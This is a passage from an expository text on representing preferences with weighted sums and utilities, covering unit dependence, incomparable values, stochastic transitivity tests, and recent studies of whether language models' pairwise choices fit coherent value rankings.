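With the unscaled weights, every row gives the city route an overall score of −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, and all three rows rank any other routes the same way. Efficiency has the larger weight in two rows and the smaller weight in the third, although the traveller's preferences haven't changed. The exchange rate is the same in every row, with a litre of fuel worth five minutes. The motorway takes three minutes longer but saves 0.8 litres, which are worth four minutes, so the traveller prefers it. If we switched to minutes and kept the weights at 2 and 1, the scores would be −38 for the city route and −43.2 for the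 motorway, and the traveller would appear to prefer the city route.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weighted sum depends on the units. They also prove that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves every overall ranking unchanged, whatever the weights. As the example shows, rankings can change if each score has its own multiplier.

The numbers experts give also depend on the units. The city route's advantage in efficiency gives a y of 0.574 if time is measured in tens of minutes and 0.953 if it is measured in minutes, so an expert who gives either number has implicitly chosen a unit. Answers such as "the first" or "the second" contain no unit. Any change to a score that preserves its order fits these answers equally well, so the scale must come from people's overall choices and from technical details such as the limits on the network's output.

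In Roadworld, the researchers divided each kind of cost by its highest total on any path. This puts the scores on similar scales but makes the weights depend on the network. Suppose an agent gives time and fuel equal weights, and a new detour then doubles the longest travel time. This halves all the time scores, so the same preferences now require weights of 0.67 for time and 0.33 for fuel.

A list of learned weights is therefore not a value order, but it can be used to compare people who share the same scores. In the train study, the group with weights of 0.70 for time and 0.04 for cost would pay far more to save a minute than the group with weights of 0.05 and 0.89, whatever units time and cost are measured in.

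### Preferences that no weights can represent

A weighted sum, like any single utility function, either ranks or ties every pair of outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction to their train study that human preferences may be incomplete because values are incommensurable. But their data format has no option for incomparable outcomes, so a person who can't compare two outcomes has to choose one or call them equal.

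In the taxi example from the small-improvement argument, the city prefers P⁺ to P and can't compare F with either. Suppose it answers "equal" for both pairs that include F. No scores fit all three answers, because ties between scores are transitive. With one comparison of each pair, the cross-entropy is lowest when P⁺ scores about 0.76 more than F, and F about 0.76 more than P. These scores would represent the city as preferring P⁺ to F and F to P, each with a p of about 0.68, although it has neither preference.

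Some complete rankings don't fit a weighted sum either. An agent that judges the three taxi contracts by the lower of their two scores would choose the balanced contract C, which is not the best under any weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a neural network could combine the scores more flexibly, but they note that the result would be much harder to interpret.

A more cautious program could keep all the weights that fit an agent's choices and rank one outcome above another only if that ranking holds under all of them, much like the test over all admissible weights. After the traveller chose the motorway, it would keep every efficiency weight up to 8/11 and leave many other pairs of routes unranked. But these gaps would reflect missing information about the traveller, who may have a complete ranking. To learn about gaps in the traveller's own preferences, the program would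 have to offer "I can't compare these" as a separate answer from "equal".

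## Testing whether language models' choices fit a value ranking

A program that fits one score to each outcome always produces a ranking, even for an agent that has none. This is a particular problem for language models, because nobody has written down a value order to check the result against, and a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Researchers therefore test whether a model's choices show the pattern that a ranking would produce.

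### From noisy choices to utilities

Suppose a language model chooses between taxi policies A and B many times and picks A in 73 per cent of the trials. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of such splits in 1927. In his model, each option has a fixed utility u, but at every choice the chooser adds a new random error to each utility and takes the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and come from the same normal distribution, the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference u(A) − u(B).

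The Bradley–Terry model, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used to learn scores, assumes a slightly different distribution of errors and gives nearly the same probabilities.

Fitting either model means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B in 73 per cent of trials, A's utility is 1 higher than B's. If B also beats C in 73 per cent of trials, A's utility is 2 higher than C's, and A should beat C in 88 per cent.

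Now suppose that the language model chooses A over C in only 60 per cent of the trials. No utilities reproduce all three shares. The best fit predicts 61 per cent for A over B, 61 per cent for B over C and 72 per cent for A over C, so its most one-sided prediction is for the pair with the most evenly split choices. Yet it correctly predicts the more frequent choice in every pair, so a researcher who checked only those predictions would report perfect accuracy.

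### What a ranking implies about probabilities

Write p(x, y) for the probability that a model picks x over y. There are several ways to extend transitivity to such probabilities.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then p(x, z) is at least 1/2. The majority choices then fit a ranking.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: under the same condition, p(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z).
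- *Mixture condition*: p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) is never more than 1.

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models imply the strong condition because the utility difference between x and z is at least as large as either of the two differences that add up to it.

The mixture condition applies to a chooser that has several linear orders and draws one at random for each choice. Within one linear order, each of the three terms is 1 or 0. If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In every other case, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the total is at most 1. Since the total is never more than 1 for a single order, its average over several orders is never more than 1 either.

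| p(x, y), p(y, z), p(x, z) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.60 | holds | fails | holds |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | fails | fails | holds |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |

The fourth row resembles the majority votes of Ana, Ben and Cleo. A model that answered like each of them a third of the time would pick safety over privacy and privacy over fairness with probability 2/3 each, but safety over fairness with probability only 1/3. It would fail the weak condition even though each person's order is transitive.

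A model can also fail the strong condition and still have a single ranking, because its errors may be larger for some options than for others. If z's appeal varies far more than x's or y's, the model may pick x over y almost every time but pick either of them over z only slightly more than half the time.

### The case for coherent utilities

Much of the recent debate responds to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025). According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 outcomes in 30 categories, made language models choose between two at a time, and fitted utilities to the choices. They concluded that the models' preferences are transitive and stable when the questions are repeated, and that larger and more capable models are more coherent. The results worry safety researchers because the fitted utilities include preferences that no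 developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven more recent language models. The outcomes fell into four domains: people of different religions saved from illness, animals saved, people from different countries saved, and political policies. For each language model and domain, they held back 5 per cent of the pairs and fitted a Thurstone model to choices from the rest. The fitted utilities predicted the held-back choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and domain was 88.9 per cent. The choices also passed checks for transitivity.

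Part of this accuracy comes from the numbers in the outcomes. In the religion domain, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes save 1,000 people and its three lowest-ranked save one, so a model that prefers larger numbers would be easy to predict. The policies contain no such numbers, and accuracy for them averaged 92.1 per cent, the lowest of the four domains. This is still high, so a single ranking summarises most of these choices well.

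An accuracy of 94 per cent is compatible with a fair number of cycles. Seven options form 21 pairs. If the choices among them contain a single cycle of three, some ranking still gets 20 of the 21 pairs right, or 95 per cent. So 94 per cent accuracy allows about one such cycle in every set of seven options, although errors on nearly equal options could also explain the misses.

Zhou and Ackerman showed each pair in both orders and counted the answers together, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. This is a sensible way to remove the effect of position from the ranking, but it hides how large that effect is.

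### Seven moral principles, two presentation orders

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, treated the two presentation orders separately. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people treat as morally relevant: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A one-sentence story illustrates a violation of each principle. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care, and a US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty.

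The researchers arranged the stories in six blocks of decreasing severity, with one story per principle in each block. A model saw all 21 pairs in a block and had to name the morally worse situation by answering "1" or "2". It then saw the same pairs with the two situations swapped. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities.

Before a language model produces a word or number, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The researchers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2", so they didn't need to repeat any question. This method excluded Anthropic's Claude, for which these probabilities aren't available, and required them to switch off reasoning in the other models.

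They tested each set for a weak ranking, a firm ranking and a mixture of rankings. A weak ranking requires the model to choose the higher-ranked option in every pair with a probability of at least 50 per cent, and a firm ranking raises that to 90 per cent. Checking triples isn't enough to test for a mixture when there are seven options, so a program searched for a weighted average of all 5,040 possible linear orders that reproduced the 21 probabilities.

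| Model | Weak ranking (of 12 sets) | Firm ranking (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Same result in both presentations (of 6 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The 36 weak rankings are far more than chance would produce. If a model decided each pair by a coin flip, its choices would fit a ranking in only 0.24 per cent of cases. All 13 sets that passed the mixture test had also passed the weak test, so 24 sets passed neither.

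The most damaging result is in the last column, which shows that swapping the two situations changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 blocks. Only two blocks, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same ranking twice. The other two stable blocks, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, both gave a cycle among the same three stories: a staff member interrupting a mayor, a boy comparing a woman to her bulldog, and a retired general refusing to buy American products.

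Some changes were extreme. In the fourth block, Grok ranked violations of physical care worst under one presentation and second least bad under the other. Llama's two rankings of the fifth block were exact opposites except for one adjacent pair.

These reversals also make the weak test less convincing on its own. If an experimenter always listed the seven stories in the same order, a model that always answered "1" would appear to have a perfectly firm ranking, but swapping the situations would reverse it. Only a ranking that stays the same after the swap is therefore evidence that a model responds to the content.

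Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgments also shift with the order of the cases. They don't claim that the effect is larger in models, and they leave open whether models that reason before answering would be more consistent.

### What averaging adds

Most studies of models' moral views average over questions and presentation orders before looking for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues did the same with their own data, averaging the 12 probabilities each model gave for each pair of principles. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages although it had failed in all 12 of its sets.

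A model's averaged choices can fit a ranking even when none of the sets of choices being averaged does. For example, if its choices form a perfect cycle under one presentation and the reverse cycle under the other, every pair averages to a tie.

| | p(x, y) | p(y, z) | p(x, z) | Weak | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation | 1 | 1 | 0 | fails | fails |
| Second presentation | 0 | 0 | 1 | fails | fails |
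| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | holds | holds |

If every set of choice probabilities passes the mixture test, their average also passes, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. On the weak test, the average can fail even when every set passes. For example, suppose the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which fit the order x, y, z, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, which fit the order y, z, x. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

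Wasson and colleagues conclude that the shared moral hierarchy is an artefact and state that the average rankings match none of the individual sets. This is true of DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2, whose average ranking appears in the detailed results for both presentations of the fourth block.

"Artefact" may also be too strong a word, because averaging over the two presentations cancels a tendency to favour one position, and what remains may be a weak response to the stories themselves. People had rated how wrong each violation was, and the mean ratings over the six blocks put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The average ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that emotional care and liberty change places. The averages may therefore reflect how bad the particular stories are rather than how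 much weight the models give each principle, a possibility that Wasson and colleagues mention. In either case, for most of these models the average ranking is a poor guide to the answer a user gets to a single question.

### Several orderings inside one model

If a single ranking often fails to fit a model's choices, the model might have several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this on seven open-weight models, with 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to say which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

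They first tested the strong condition, which any single utility with independent, identically distributed errors must satisfy. For each triple of items, they measured how far p(x, z) fell short of the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z). They then compared the average shortfall with the average expected by chance if the probabilities depended only on how far apart two items were in an overall ranking. The shortfall was larger than expected in nearly every case. For example, gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but usually sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

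The result also held when wording and presentation order were held fixed, so it doesn't come only from pooling different conditions. Its size varies widely. The typical excess shortfall was 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, which is substantial, and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but hardly matters.

They then fitted a mixture with up to five orderings. Ordering k has a weight πₖ, its own utilities and a probability αₖ of ignoring them and flipping a coin:

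p(x, y) = sum over k of πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × BTₖ(x, y)]

Here BTₖ(x, y) is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the utilities of ordering k. To check that the extra orderings didn't just fit noise, the researchers held back all the choices for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

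The researchers interpret the orderings in the moral task as distinct value systems, and human answers to the same dilemmas make this plausible. The largest human component, with a weight of 59 per cent, favours protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 per cent, favours protecting doctors, executives and other high-status people. The single ordering that fits Gemma 4 31B resembles the first component, while the orderings of the older Gemma 3 12B resemble neither.

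In the factual tasks, several models needed more than one ordering of cities by population, although only one ordering is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the most heavily weighted one. The researchers call this structured confusion. The method cannot distinguish such confusion from a plurality of values, so confusion may also explain some of the moral orderings.

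Pairwise choices also don't determine a unique mixture of orderings. An even mix of the orderings x, y, z and z, y, x gives a probability of 1/2 for every pair, and so does an even mix of x, z, y and y, z, x. In such cases, the mixture that the fitting procedure returns depends on its built-in assumptions. In tests on artificial data, the procedure recovered up to four orderings well and five less well. This casts some doubt on the result for DeepSeek-R1 on the car dilemmas, where the fit spread its weight over the equivalent of 4.9 orderings out of a maximum of five.

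### Why mixtures fit badly in one study and help in the other

Only 13 of the 60 moral choice sets passed the mixture test of Wasson and colleagues. Mixtures succeeded here, but the two studies test different things. The mixture test checks whether some mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities almost exactly, and it is very strict when a model is nearly certain. If p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both 0.99, then p(x, z) must be at least 0.98, so a model whose p(x, z) is 0.97 fails. At least one of Llama's sets fits a firm ranking and still fails the mixture test. The preprint doesn't give the test's numerical tolerance, so we can't tell how many sets failed by a tiny margin.

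The prediction study tests only whether several orderings match the choices more closely than one does. Each Bradley–Terry component is equivalent to drawing a linear order at random, and so is choosing by coin flip. Any probabilities the fitted mixture produces would therefore pass the mixture test, so the mixture can't exactly match a model that fails it. It can still make smaller errors than a single ordering.

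Pooling is probably another reason. The main data in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* combine four wordings and both presentation orders, and a mixture can fit the averaged choices even when no mixture fits the choices before averaging. Suppose a model always ranks safety, privacy and fairness as Ana does under one wording, as Ben does under a second and as Cleo does under a third. A mixture of three orderings fits the pooled choices perfectly, but the wording, not chance, determines which ordering the model uses. The researchers repeated their test of the strong condition with the wording and presentation order held fixed, but they fitted the mixtures to the pooled choices, so the fitted orderings may partly reflect how the question was asked.

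### Making one option better step by step

Ajayi and colleagues question coherence in a different way. A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may be of little use for predicting preferences among new ones, so they systematically varied the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They turned each selected statement into a ladder of seven versions, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. For instance, a ladder about freedom of worship could run from permission to pray at home to full freedom to worship, teach and build in public. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked the results, which left 100 of the 146 ladders.

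The models then chose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the resulting seven-point curves never fell as the versions improved.

When choosing between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. Win rates had a statistically significant upward trend in 77 per cent of the curves. The failures appear when versions are compared with a third option. A model may prefer version 5 to version 4, yet pick version 4 over that option more often than it picks version 5 over it.

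Not every such failure is a cycle. If a model chooses an option over a rival with probability 0.90, but chooses an improved version over the same rival with probability 0.85, it violates only the strong condition, because it still prefers both versions to the rival. It violates the weak condition only if the probability drops from above 0.5 to below it. The 59.5 per cent figure is therefore comparable to the tests of strong transitivity, not to the weak rankings in the moral study.

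The measure also gives high scores to models that don't respond to the improvements, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80 per cent, but its average win rate hardly rose from the worst version to the best, and only 58 per cent of its curves had a significant trend, the lowest share of any model. The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10 per cent, although 87 per cent of its curves had a significant trend. The researchers read that model's preferences from its probabilities, which can differ by tiny amounts and so are rarely in perfect order over seven steps.

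This matters for the claim that coherence grows with scale. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did best.

| Share of curves that never fall | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. But the score of GLM-4.5's hybrid version fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent with reasoning. The comparison of sizes is evidence against a simple link between scale and coherence, but it covers only one family, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more coherent.

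Scores also depended on the subject. With reasoning switched on, 89 per cent of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. The researchers suspect that scores are lowest where people disagree most because models reproduce the disagreements in their training texts.

### Whether fitted utilities guide behaviour

Even a perfectly coherent ranking would only describe what a model picks when asked. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities they had fitted also work as incentives. They asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages into English. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if its text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in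 one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then compared the two texts without seeing the promise.

| Difference between the two prompts | Side tested | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| outcome the model ranks high or low | high-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| strong appeal to make an effort, or none | strong appeal | 76.8% |
| "world-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
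| harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one either. The other rows rule out some easy explanations for this. The models could write better when told to, and the judges could tell the difference. The models also didn't simply ignore what the competition would pay for, since quality fell when success would fund something harmful.

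The percentages exclude ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, so there may be an effect too small for the judges to notice. A model could also prefer some outcomes without believing that an essay would bring them about, although that would make it harder to explain why harmful outcomes made a difference. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training may explain the effect of harmful outcomes without any reference to utilities.

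Fitted preferences may still influence some behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice and refusing requests are choices between options, so they more closely resemble the tests researchers use to measure utilities. A designer can therefore use a fitted ranking to predict similar choices, with some allowance for wording and position, but has little reason to treat it as a set of goals that the model pursues in everything it does.

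### When a gap looks like a cycle

All these experiments force a choice, so they assume completeness. The researchers handle other answers in ways that remove any sign of a gap in the ranking. Wasson and colleagues ask for a number only and rescale the probabilities of "1" and "2" to sum to 1. Zhou and Ackerman count an unusable answer as half a vote for each option, which turns a refusal into a tie. Ajayi and colleagues leave such answers out of their accuracy figures. The mixture model has a coin-flip term because language models often decline to choose or say that they are picking at random, and either response could reflect a tie or a gap.

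Forced choices can also make a coherent agent that leaves some values unranked look incoherent. In the city's five-value order, data security outranks privacy, and fairness is unranked against both. Suppose a model with exactly this order is forced to choose and decides the unranked pairs almost at random, picking privacy over fairness 51 per cent of the time and fairness over data security 51 per cent of the time. It never picks privacy over data security. Its majority choices then form a cycle, so it fails the weak test. It also fails the mixture test, since 0.51 + 0.51 − 0 is more than 1. Someone relying on these tests would conclude that the model has no ranking, even though its value order is transitive.
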